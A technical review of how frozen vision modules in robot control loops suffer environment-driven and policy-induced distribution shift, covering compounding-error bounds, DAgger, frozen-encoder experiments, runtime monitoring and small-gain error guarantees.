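# Distribution shift in frozen vision modules under closed-loop robot control, and how it is detected, bounded and assured

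## How a fixed vision module and a controller affect each other

Robots that act on camera or depth images commonly use two components. A perception module turns each image into a more compact output, such as an estimate of the robot's position, a set of detected obstacles, or a vector of numerical features. A policy, which may be a hand-designed control law or another trained network, uses that output to choose the robot's actions. Engineers usually train the perception module first, on recorded data, measure its error on test images from the same recordings, and leave its weights unchanged afterward. "Distribution shift" means a difference between those test images and the images the robot's camera captures in use. Changes in weather, lighting or furniture cause some of this shift. The robot causes the rest, because its actions determine where the camera goes next, and the module's errors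 affect those actions.

The robot's state at time t, x(t), covers whatever matters for its motion, such as position, heading and speed. The state and the surroundings together determine the image. The vision module converts the image into an estimate x̂(t), the policy converts the estimate into an action, and the robot's physics converts the state and action into the next state x(t+1), which determines the next image. Control engineers call this closed-loop operation. In an open-loop test, the images come from a recording, so a wrong estimate has no effect on later images. In closed loop, a wrong estimate also changes how the robot moves, so the next image differs from the one a correct estimate would have led to.

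### Two senses of "frozen"

In robot learning, "frozen" usually means that engineers train a policy on top of an encoder, a network that turns an image into a feature vector, without updating the encoder's weights. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of freezing in a small manipulation policy that starts from DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder trained without labels. When the encoder was updated along with the rest of the policy, the policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Freezing the encoder lowered the success rate by 19.8 percentage points. The general-purpose features probably lacked detail that the arm needed, or made that detail hard to extract. New surroundings don't explain the drop, because LIBERO's tests follow the distribution of its demonstrations.

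"Frozen" can also mean that the weights stop changing once the robot is deployed, however they were trained. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, studies this case, in which a network is trained offline and then fixed inside a control loop, where its own outputs alter the distribution of states on which it was trained. The two senses are independent. For example, the best policy of Chen and colleagues adapts its encoder throughout training but could still run with fixed weights on a robot. Because the weights are fixed at deployment, an error can persist for as long as the robot keeps meeting the same views, and freezing the encoder during policy training limits what a better policy can do about it.

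### Two sources of shift

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of distribution shift for a quadruped walking among furniture. The room may contain objects unlike any in the training data, or the robot's planner may take it to a spot where it views the furniture from an unfamiliar angle or distance. The second is an example of policy-induced shift, which the paper calls closed-loop distribution shift, and it can arise even in a room that the training data include.

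Environment shift is a change that the robot's actions do not cause. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to act in a simulated house from frozen DINOv2 features. Its success rate fell from 0.99 in the training house to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80 at three levels of changed surface appearance.

A thought experiment can usually separate policy-induced shift from environmental shift. If the policy changes while the world stays the same, any resulting change in the distribution of images is policy-induced. Changes that appear when the robot repeats the same path in a different world are environmental. In practice, one kind of shift often causes the other. For example, rain changes how lane markings look, so the vision module misplaces the lane and the car drifts. The camera then sees the road from an angle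 missing from the training data, which would be a problem in dry weather too.

### Why test error does not carry over

Let e(x) be the module's error at state x. A held-out test set estimates the average of e over the recorded states, but the robot's behaviour depends on e at the states its policy visits. If those sets of states match, the average error is the same over both. When the policy reaches states that the recordings lack, more test images from the same recordings make the estimate more precise but give no direct evidence about the average error over the visited states. Lippi points out that engineers cannot safely collect data from an unstable machine unless a baseline controller keeps it upright, so the data cluster around the states where that controller holds it.

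Research on automated driving supports this, though most of it evaluates whole driving policies and so concerns the perception module only indirectly. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. The first is that an open-loop test scores a policy on the expert driver's states, while a closed-loop test scores it on the states that the policy brings about. Open-loop scores also penalise manoeuvres that differ from the expert's but are equally valid, and they leave out the reactions of other road users. Earlier experiments in two driving simulators, cited in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), found little or no correlation between offline prediction accuracy and driving performance. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni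 and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker correlation in simulation than previous studies had reported. Offline data are still useful, however. Aich et al. also built an offline metric from the model's epistemic uncertainty, the part of its uncertainty that comes from a lack of relevant training data, and improved the correlation by over 13% compared with earlier offline metrics.

### A loop with one number

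The following is a constructed illustration. Let x be a robot's sideways distance from the path it should follow, and let it change according to

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x̂(t).

Without control, the distance grows by 20% at each step. The policy counters this with the action −0.7x̂(t). The training images cover |x| ≤ 1, where the module is exact. Outside that range, it outputs 1 or −1, with the correct sign. The test images come from the same range, |x| ≤ 1, so the test error is zero.

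Inside the range the loop works well, since 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and the distance halves at every step. Suppose a push carries the robot to some x above 1. The estimate stays at 1, so the action stays at −0.7 and the next state is 1.2x − 0.7. A robot at exactly x = 3.5 stays there, but this point is unstable because any gap between x and 3.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step.

| Step | x, starting from 3.4 | Module error | x, starting from 3.6 | Module error |
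|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 2.88 | 1.88 | 4.12 | 3.12 |
| 15 | 1.96 | 0.96 | 5.04 | 4.04 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0 | 7.33 | 6.33 |

A robot that starts at 3.4 is back inside the training range after 18 steps, but one that starts at 3.6 never returns, and the module's error grows with the distance. The module's initial errors are nearly the same in both cases, and an exact module would have halved the distance from either start.

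The largest push that the robot survives, 3.5, depends on the whole loop. It rises to 5 if the policy's factor is 1.0 instead of 0.7, and falls to 1.5 if the factor is 0.3. This limit varies more than threefold even though the module is identical in each case and has a test error of zero.

Milder errors displace the robot without destabilising it. If the module reads 0.1 too high within its range, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.07, which settles at −0.14 instead of 0. Lippi derives a general version of this result for a fixed network that works alongside a stabilising controller. If errors in the network's parameters affect the action at all, the trajectory shifts by a bounded, nonzero amount. That network adjusts the control signal and does not process images, but a biased estimate from a vision module enters the loop in much the same way. The analysis holds only near the intended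 trajectory.

### How mistakes accumulate over a task

Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, supplies a more general account of the same effect. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that a learned policy influences the inputs on which it is later tested, and derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε at the states the expert visits, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the task lasts T steps. Then

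J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the expert.

The square arises because one mistake can lead to many more. At each step, the chance of a first mistake is at most about ε. After that mistake, the robot may be in states that no demonstration covered, where nothing limits its error rate, so every remaining step may go wrong. A first mistake at step 1 can spoil T steps, one at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on. Weighted by ε, these add up to roughly εT²/2 bad steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to others.

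This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction takes the previous one as input. For the same ε and T, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Training starts from the expert's demonstrations. The engineers then let the learned policy run, record the states it gets into, and ask the expert what the right action would have been at each of them. They add these labelled states to the data, train the next policy on everything collected so far, and repeat. After N rounds they keep the policy that does best in validation. Its guarantee is

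J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where ε_N is the average error, over all the states collected, of the best policy that the learner could have chosen in hindsight. The quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T.

The square disappears because the error rate now refers to the states that the learner itself visits. A run in which the learner acts for ten steps before the expert takes over differs by one action from a run in which it acts for eleven. That action is wrong with some small probability, and if wrong it adds at most u to the total cost. Extending the comparison over all T steps gives T such terms. With ε = ε_N = 0.001, u = 4 and T = 100, the older bound allows an extra cost of 10, while the growing term in DAgger's bound is 0.4. For T = 500 the figures are 250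 and 2, so a task five times as long multiplies the first by 25 and the second by 5.

These numbers depend on four assumptions. An expert must be able to supply the correct action at any state the learner reaches, including dangerous ones. The learning algorithm must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Mistakes must be recoverable, because if one wrong action sends the robot over a cliff, u is of order T and the advantage disappears. Finally, ε_N must be small, which requires that some available policy can reproduce the expert's actions at the newly collected states.

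Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, they trained a linear controller to steer from small images of a track that the kart could fall off. More laps by the human expert did not help, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy trained only on demonstrations often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle until DAgger's later rounds added them.

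The quadratic bound can be too optimistic for robots with continuous actions, because it assumes that a learner can match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That assumption is reasonable for button presses but much less so for steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some control problems the error in execution exceeds the error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in T. For smooth, deterministic policies, this can happen even when the dynamics damp out disturbances. When the dynamics may be unstable, as in the scalar loop, no method that learns from recorded demonstrations alone can rule it out. They also show that plain imitation limits the compounding of errors if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations spread widely enough over the states. Wider coverage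 also helps in the scalar loop, where a module that was exact up to |x| = 2 would double the threshold to 7.

### When the error lies in a frozen encoder

When DAgger retrains the policy but leaves the encoder fixed, the policy can respond only to differences between images that the encoder preserves in its features. If two images produce the same features but require different actions, a policy that reads only the current features cannot match the expert on both. The error ε_N then has a lower bound that new labels cannot reduce.

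The scalar module has this defect in a mild form. It outputs 1 at both x = 1 and x = 3.6, while an expert who sees the true distance would choose actions of −0.7 and −2.52. DAgger would add the label −2.52 to the existing −0.7, and a least-squares fit to equal numbers of each would give −1.61. This would raise the threshold from 3.5 to about 8. But any fixed action at output 1 still leaves a threshold at five times the action's size. A policy with memory could improve on this by pushing harder the longer the output stays at 1.

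Memory does not help if the encoder drops a direction of motion completely. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove for linear systems that a controller acting on encoder features, even with their whole history, can stabilise the system if and only if the encoder preserves every unstable mode, meaning every direction along which a disturbance does not die out by itself. In a constructed example, the state has two parts, p and q. p grows by 20% per step unless the controller acts on it, while q shrinks by itself and does not respond to the controller. If the encoder outputs only q, it produces identical features for two runs that start with the same q but with p = 0.01 in one and p = −0.01 in the other. The controller therefore takes identical actions in both runs, and the gap of 0.02 between them grows to about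 180 after 50 steps. At most one of the runs can end with p near zero, and more labels would not change the features.

An encoder can lose track of a system's unstable modes even when its training appears to succeed. Toso and colleagues prove that a standard objective, which rewards features that are predictable from one step to the next and varied overall, can reach its minimum while the encoder discards all the unstable modes. In their experiment with a pole balanced on a cart, a linear controller designed on such features kept the pole up in none of ten trials. It succeeded in all ten after they added a training loss that requires the features to reveal which actions were taken. But planners that searched over sequences of actions succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials with the original features. Those features still contained enough information about the pole for the planners, and the linear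 controller failed because the local linear model it relied on was inadequate. A robot's failure with frozen features therefore does not by itself prove that the encoder has lost information.

Where the loss is real, the learner may be unable to replicate the expert everywhere. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats this problem, which can arise, for instance, because the learner perceives less than the expert. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and the learner has to interact with the environment to find out which are serious. Sometimes it should avoid situations that only the expert can handle. The alternatives are to retrain the encoder or add a sensor.

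### Ways to respond

One of the main responses to an imperfect module is to bound its error away from its training data, and the scalar loop is simple enough to try this out. Suppose an engineer knows only that the error is zero up to |x| = 1 and grows by at most one unit for each unit beyond. Outside the training range, the next distance is then at most 0.5|x| + 0.7(|x| − 1), which is less than |x| when |x| is below 3.5. The engineer can therefore recover the threshold from the bound without knowing what the module outputs. If the engineer could guarantee only that the error grows by at most two units for each unit beyond |x| = 1, the guaranteed region would shrink to |x| below about 1.56.

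Verification uses the module itself to compute every state the loop can reach from a given set of starting states. For the scalar loop, this takes one line of algebra. For a neural network that processes camera images, it also requires a mathematical model of how states produce images, and the result holds for that model.

A runtime monitor checks the system during operation. Near the path the estimate halves at every step, so two consecutive outputs of 1 are a sign of trouble. A monitor using that rule would raise a warning after a push to 3.6, but also after a push to 3.4, from which the robot recovers unaided. How to respond to a warning is a separate design decision. A fallback controller can override the policy. Using an action of −1.0 instead of −0.7 while the output stays at 1 raises the threshold from 3.5 to 5. Engineers can also adapt the module with labelled images from further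 out, but it is then no longer frozen and its old test results no longer apply.

Each of these measures may leave states from which the robot does not recover. A safety case is the argument, with supporting evidence, that these states will not occur in the intended use or will occur rarely enough. For the scalar loop, the evidence might be measurements of how far gusts or collisions push the robot off its path. If no measured deviation came near 3.5, the original module would be acceptable for that use, but a windier site would need new measurements.

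## Frozen general-purpose encoders in simulated and real robot tasks

Robot-learning researchers often build a policy on an encoder that another group trained on ordinary photographs or video and released for general use. The training images rarely include views from the robot that will use the encoder, so it works outside its training data even before the robot's actions add any shift. Experiments since 2022 have given conflicting results on how well this works, and much of the difference seems to depend on what researchers changed between training and testing.

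### Training the encoder and attaching a policy

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024) describes how several of these encoders learn. R3M learns from 5 million frames of Ego4D, first-person videos of people's activities. It learns to give frames that are close in time more similar features than distant frames, and to align the video with written descriptions of it. VC-1 learns by filling in hidden patches of 5.6 million images from Ego4D, robot manipulation, indoor navigation and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. DINOv2 learns from 142 million images by reproducing the output that a slowly changing copy of itself gives for another crop of the same image. None of these objectives involves the actions or the goal of the robot that later uses the encoder.

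To attach a policy, engineers feed the encoder's output to a much smaller network that chooses the action. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, by Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, describes an agent with 0.21 million trained parameters on top of a version of DINOv2 that has about a billion. A single image does not show speed, so the small network often receives features from several recent frames. The encoder's output may be one "global" vector for the whole image or a "dense" grid with a vector for each patch, which keeps more information about where things are. The policy learns by imitation or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward.

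This training can leave the encoder unchanged or change it to varying degrees. Freezing keeps the features of any given image the same, so the encoder retains what it learned from its large dataset, including any insensitivity to lighting or texture, along with its gaps. Full fine-tuning updates every weight to suit the task. This can recover missing detail, but the task's images are few and alike, so the encoder may lose abilities that those images do not require. Partial fine-tuning is a compromise that updates only some layers, usually the last ones. Training from scratch starts from random weights, often in a much smaller network, and the encoder learns only from the task's images.

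All four methods usually keep the encoder's weights fixed once the robot is deployed, so the experiments compare ways of preparing a frozen module.

### Early claims for and against frozen features

Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, made an early case for freezing pre-trained encoders. They trained policies by imitation in four simulated domains, ranging from indoor navigation to dexterous-hand manipulation. Every frozen pre-trained encoder they tried did better than an encoder trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. They averaged results over five training runs with different random seeds. Outside navigation, each task had only 25 to 100 demonstrations, which is very little data for training a vision encoder from scratch.

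Parisi and colleagues also found that features suited to recognition may not suit control. To recognise a cup, an encoder should produce similar features whatever the cup's pose, but grasping the cup requires information about its pose. When they trained an encoder to ignore only changes in colour, policies built on it did clearly worse in three of the four domains. An encoder trained to ignore only changes in cropping did as well as the standard version or better.

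The from-scratch baseline in such comparisons was weak. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) improved it by randomly shifting each training image by a small amount, then compared it with three frozen encoders on 17 tasks. When a simulated hand had to reorient a pen, the shifts raised the from-scratch policy's success rate from 22% to 75%, while the best frozen encoder reached 81%. When a real arm had to pick up an object, they raised it from 25% to 55%, compared with 35% for the best frozen encoder. The real-robot figures come from only 20 trials per method and task, across two seeds. Hansen and colleagues concluded that frozen features had no general advantage on the standard tasks, but conjectured that they would matter more in tasks that, unlike the standard ones, require policies to cope with new visual conditions.

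Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 14 pre-trained vision models in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control* and found that a model's usefulness depended heavily on the policy learning method used with it.

### Conflicting results in model-based reinforcement learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent also learns a world model, which predicts the next features and the reward from the current features and a possible action. The agent can use these predictions to plan or practise. Schneider and colleagues put frozen encoders into two such algorithms, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on ten simulated tasks. They varied colours, sizes, objects and positions, trained the agents on 80% of the variations and tested them on the other 20%. Most DreamerV3 results used six seeds with 200 test episodes each.

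Frozen features did not help. Agents that learned their vision from scratch usually needed no more experience than the others, and they had the highest average scores on the unseen variations. They also did better than agents with encoders pre-trained on images of the same tasks. To find out why, Schneider and colleagues tested the world models on 200 recorded trajectories of a pendulum task. Agents with larger errors in predicting the reward tended to perform worse (correlation −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state had little relation to performance (−0.22). The frozen features may therefore have lacked information about the reward, or made it hard to extract.

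In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) repeated part of this experiment and then made the shift more severe. They used DreamerV3 with DINOv2 and with CLIP, an encoder that learned to match images with captions. They tested each encoder in three ways: frozen, with the last quarter of its layers fine-tuned, and with all layers fine-tuned. They compared the results with a small network trained from scratch, and ran each version with three seeds.

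In one task, a simulated arm with a wrist camera picked up household objects from a table. With new objects in new positions, the from-scratch agent again did best, and returns fell by an average of only 4.7%. When Jones and colleagues also replaced the light wooden table used throughout training with a darker one, the from-scratch agent's return fell by 106%, which is worse than acting at random. The agent with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 28%. In simulated highway driving, the from-scratch agent lost 79% of its return in moderately bad weather and 87% in severe weather and darkness. The agent with frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%.

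Full fine-tuning kept much of its return in the milder weather but collapsed in the severe conditions. Partial fine-tuning did better than freezing under the hardest shift in three of the four combinations of encoder and task, all except DINOv2 in the driving task. Each version had three seeds, so the difference between freezing and partial fine-tuning is less certain than the collapse of the from-scratch agents.

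Another way to limit forgetting is to run a frozen encoder beside a trainable one and give the policy both sets of features. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, using vision-language-action policies, large pre-trained models that map images and an instruction directly to robot actions. One such model, OpenVLA, already has two encoders. Freezing one and training the other raised its average success rate on four simulated tasks from 35% to 56% in surroundings that resembled the training data.

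Grover and colleagues also changed how the model represents its actions and mixed ordinary image-and-text data into the training. With these two changes and no frozen encoder, the model scored 73.1% under altered backgrounds, textures, lighting and camera positions, compared with 52.4% for the original OpenVLA. Also freezing one of the two encoders raised the score to 76.6%, so most of the improvement under shift did not require a frozen encoder.

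### Changing one visual property at a time

A new table or a foggy road changes many things in an image at once. Srivastava and colleagues separated these changes in five simulated houses, where an agent had to reach a named object such as a bed. Each altered house kept the original floor plan, object positions and 25 starting poses, so only its appearance changed. They tested eight types of agent with five seeds per house, for a total of 25 runs per type.

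Averaged over the types, new materials on the walls, floors and ceilings lowered the success rate from 0.94 to 0.66. New lighting lowered it only to 0.92, and added clutter had no measurable effect. Replacing the goal object with a different-looking one of the same kind lowered the average to 0.86, but the effect varied widely. An agent trained from scratch with PPO, a standard method without a world model, fell from 0.94 to 0.58, while every agent with a frozen encoder stayed at or above 0.82.

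The next table shows combined changes for five of the agents. MAE is an encoder that, like VC-1, learned by filling in hidden patches.

| Learning method and encoder | Original house | New clutter, lighting, sky and objects | New surfaces as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2, from scratch | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
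| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

(A separate evaluation of the last agent in the same fully altered house gave 0.80, because its planning is partly random and some of its models had to be retrained.)

Frozen MAE features did no better than training from scratch, so freezing alone was not enough. DINOv2 helped under both learning methods, but new surfaces still caused most of the remaining loss. The new surfaces alone lowered average success from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. Each house had only one set of new materials, so different materials could give a very different average.

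The size of the change in the image poorly predicted how much performance fell. Replacing the goal object shifted the distribution of colours by about one level on a 256-level scale, yet reduced the from-scratch PPO agent's success rate by 36 percentage points. New lighting shifted the colours about five times as much but left that agent's success rate unchanged. A runtime monitor based on overall colour statistics would wrongly rank the lighting change as the more harmful of the two.

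### Why the model-based results differ

DINOv2 helped the model-based agent of Srivastava and colleagues but not those of Schneider and colleagues. The later paper lists three differences that might explain this and describes them as untested, although other results are relevant to each.

One possible explanation is that Schneider and colleagues passed the frozen features through a single linear layer, which may have been too simple. They partly tested this with VC-1 in DreamerV3 on a handful of tasks, and found that several nonlinear layers made a negligible difference. Jones and colleagues also used a linear layer and still found large benefits, so this explanation looks weak.

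Another possible explanation is that the scenes in the earlier study looked less like the indoor images in the later one, but this probably isn't the whole explanation either. In the table-top task of Jones and colleagues, the pre-trained encoders did worse than the one trained from scratch when objects and positions changed, but some of them did much better than it when the table changed too. The arm, the simulator and the encoders were the same in both tests.

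The remaining difference, how much the training scenes varied, fits the results best. Schneider and colleagues' agents saw many colours and sizes during training, so an encoder trained from scratch could learn to ignore those properties. In the other two studies, the table, the weather or the wall materials stayed nearly constant until the test, so nothing in training taught a from-scratch encoder to ignore them. DINOv2, however, had already been trained on millions of varied images.

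A direct test would train both kinds of agent on many different tables and then test them on a new one. If the from-scratch agent caught up, variation during training would explain the conflict. The variation would probably have to be realistic, since randomly varying brightness, contrast and colour helped little when Srivastava and colleagues trained a PPO agent that way. Its success rate under the full set of changes was 0.34, compared with 0.29 without the random variation in training.

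### Features organised by object

How an encoder arranges its output can also affect how a policy copes with a new scene. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) compared global and dense features with object-centric ones. An object-centric encoder represents the image as a small number of vectors, called slots, each ideally describing one object. Their basic object-centric encoder added ten slots on top of DINOv2, whose dense output has 196 vectors. The policies learned by imitation, with all the encoders frozen.

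In MetaWorld, a set of simulated table-top tasks, the researchers ran three seeds with 50 trials per task. Replacing dense DINOv2 features with slots raised the success rate from 0.27 to 0.48 with new textures and from 0.52 to 0.71 with new lighting, but lowered it from 0.39 to 0.21 with distracting objects on the table. On a real arm with four tasks, slots raised the success rate from 0.06 to 0.27 with distractors and from 0.08 to 0.29 with new textures. Each of these real-arm rates comes from 48 trials, so 0.06 is three successes. Training the slots on robot videos raised the rates further, to 0.37 with distractors and 0.44 with new textures.

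Distractors lowered success because the encoder had a limited number of slots. When the scene held more objects than slots, the encoder put features of a distractor in the same slot as the gripper or the target. Chapin and colleagues tested this in MetaWorld by changing the number of slots in the version trained on robot videos and training a new policy each time. With distractors, success was 0.34 for four slots, 0.46 for ten and 0.60 for twenty. Without distractors, moving from ten slots to twenty lowered success from 0.76 to about 0.61, probably because the encoder split single objects into several parts.

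Clutter mattered far more here than in the simulated houses, where it consisted of two to eight small objects that did not get in the way. A ranking of visual changes by severity for one task may therefore not hold for another.

### Predicting success from the features

Running policies is slow, especially on real robots, so a quick test that predicts which encoder will work best would be useful. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, tested how accurately a linear layer can recover the simulator's state from an encoder's features. The state includes each object's position, orientation and material, the robot's joint angles and the lighting. For nine encoders, they compared this accuracy with the success of policies trained on the frozen features with 50 demonstrations per task.

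In four simulated settings, with 100 trials per task, the correlation between score and success ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. The simulated score predicted the ranking of five encoders on two real-arm tasks about as well. The policies' error in predicting recorded actions predicted success much less well, with correlations between −0.47 and 0.02. This agrees with the driving studies in which open-loop error was a poor predictor of closed-loop performance.

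The correlation of 0.69 is based on only nine encoders, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.05 to 0.93 by the standard formula. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Dong and colleagues added state prediction to the training of five encoders while fine-tuning them with the policy. Success rates in MetaWorld rose by 3 to 7 percentage points for all five.

Studies disagree on whether accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs predicts task performance. Dong and colleagues found almost no average correlation between accuracy and success across nine encoders, while Jones and colleagues found correlations of 0.92 and 0.86 between accuracy and returns under their hardest shifts. But Jones and colleagues compared versions of just two encoders after different amounts of fine-tuning, so low accuracy was a sign that an encoder had forgotten what it once learned. ImageNet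 accuracy may therefore reveal damage from fine-tuning without helping engineers choose between encoders.

No encoder was best in every setting. Dong and colleagues report that R3M did well in a simulator designed to resemble real robot scenes, but in Chapin and colleagues' experiments, policies built on it failed every trial under distribution shift.

### Separating encoder error from policy error

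Most of these experiments change how a scene looks and then count successes. As in the pole-balancing experiment of Toso and colleagues, a failure could come from the encoder or from whatever acts on its features, and the success rate does not show which.

Srivastava and colleagues gave two of their agents the same frozen DINOv2 features. When only the surfaces were new, one agent succeeded at a rate of 0.72 and the other at 0.89. Any given image produced identical features in both, so the gap must come from other differences between the agents, including the views their actions led to.

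The success rates also combine the effects of environment shift and policy-induced shift. When Jones and colleagues darkened the table, the arm trained from scratch tended to turn its camera away from the table. The new texture started the failure, but the arm's own movement then took the table out of view.

To isolate policy-induced shift, researchers could train a policy by imitation on a frozen encoder and test it without changing the scene. Using images from the expert's trajectories, they would fit a small decoder that estimates the robot's true state from the encoder's features. They would then compare the decoder's average error on other expert trajectories with its average error on trajectories that the policy produces from the same starting positions. Because the scene is unchanged, any difference comes from where the policy goes. Imitation suits this test better than reinforcement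 learning, in which the agent trains on its own trajectories and so has already seen many of the views that its behaviour produces.

A larger error on the policy's paths could still come from the decoder, which was trained only on the expert's images. The researchers could check this by fitting a second decoder to images from some of the policy's trajectories and testing it on the rest. If the error drops to its former level, the features still contain the information, and retraining the policy with labels from its own states, as DAgger does, may be enough. If the error stays high even with a flexible decoder, the encoder has probably lost the information, and relabelling will not help. The distinction also matters when a frozen encoder feeds a safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions.

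Repeating the measurement in a repainted scene would show how the two kinds of shift combine. A simulator can place the camera at exactly the expert's original poses in the new scene, so that only the appearance changes. Suppose the average position errors, in centimetres, were as follows (constructed numbers):

| Scene | Expert's path | Policy's path |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 |
| Repainted | 5 | 11 |

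The new paint adds 3 cm of error on the expert's path, and the policy's own movements add 1 cm in the original scene. Together they add 9 cm. The extra 5 cm arises because the paint causes errors that lead the robot to views where the encoder is even less accurate. A test that replayed the expert's poses in the repainted scene would measure an error of 5 cm, but the error would be 11 cm with the policy controlling the robot.

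None of the experiments above includes this comparison, though some come close. Schneider and colleagues measured prediction errors on one recorded set of trajectories, which makes the world models comparable but leaves out the effect of each agent's own movements. Dong and colleagues report a single score per encoder and environment, which does not distinguish the expert's views from the policy's. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing the agents' internal features at the same poses in the original and altered houses. That would measure the effect of appearance on the features, which corresponds to the first column of the table. The second column would require images from the paths the agents actually take.

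## Bounding the error of a camera-steered vehicle near its training data

The feedback between vision errors and a robot's motion levels off if each round adds less error than the one before. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) uses this to derive a condition under which the controller keeps a camera-steered vehicle close to its training data. Applying the condition requires a value for how quickly the vision module's error grows with distance from those data.

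### A model of error near the training data

Dean and colleagues consider a vehicle whose state follows

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Hw(t),

where u is the action, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and the engineers know the matrices A, B and H. The camera image is an unknown function of the state. A given state therefore always produces the same image, so the model includes policy-induced shift but leaves out rain, new lighting and other environment shift.

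A vision module, fixed after training, estimates part of the state, typically the position. Let e(x) be its error at state x, and let ε₀ be the largest error at any training state. The engineers can measure ε₀ because they know the vehicle's true position in the training data. Dean and colleagues assume that within a radius r of every training state x_d,

|e(x) − e(x_d)| ≤ s|x − x_d|.

The slope s is the most the error can change per unit of distance from a training state, so at distance d from the data the error is at most ε₀ + sd. The "safe set" contains every state close enough to a training state for this kind of bound to stay below the largest error the controller can tolerate. "Safe" means only that the module is accurate there, so the set could include a state in which the vehicle is about to hit a wall.

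### The condition on the controller

The safe set is useful only if the vehicle stays inside it. Because the controller is linear, a single gain γ bounds the effect of vision errors on the motion. If the errors never exceed 1 cm, they never move the vehicle more than γ cm from where it would otherwise be. Dean and colleagues limit γ by designing the controller with system level synthesis, in which engineers choose how disturbances and measurement errors will affect the vehicle and then compute a controller that produces those effects.

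Let ρ be the largest distance from the training states that the vehicle would reach with a perfect module, because of gusts or because its route differs from the training route. If the vision errors are at most ē, then d ≤ ρ + γē. The slope bound gives ē ≤ ε₀ + sd. Combining the two gives

d ≤ (ρ + γε₀)/(1 − γs),

provided that γs is below 1 and the result does not exceed r, beyond which the slope bound no longer applies. The error itself stays at or below (ε₀ + sρ)/(1 − γs). (The paper prints this second formula without the s in front of ρ, but the steps of its proof lead to the version given here.) Control engineers call this a small-gain argument, because it requires the product of the gains around the loop to be less than 1.

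As a constructed example, suppose that ρ = 0, ε₀ = 0.05 m, s = 0.3 and γ = 2. An error of 0.05 m can move the vehicle 0.10 m from the training data, where the error can reach 0.08 m. That error can move the vehicle 0.16 m away, and so on. Each increase is 0.6 times the previous one, so the distance never exceeds 0.25 m. With γ = 4, each increase is 1.2 times the previous one, and the argument gives no bound. A planned deviation can raise the bound by more than its own size. With γ = 2, a route that runs 0.10 m from the training data raises the bound from 0.25 m to 0.50 m.

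The condition can be much stricter than necessary. In the one-number loop described earlier, the gain is γ = 0.7/(1 − 0.5) = 1.4 and the error grows by one unit per unit of distance beyond the training range. The product is 1.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee after a push out of that range, even though the loop recovers from any push below 3.5.

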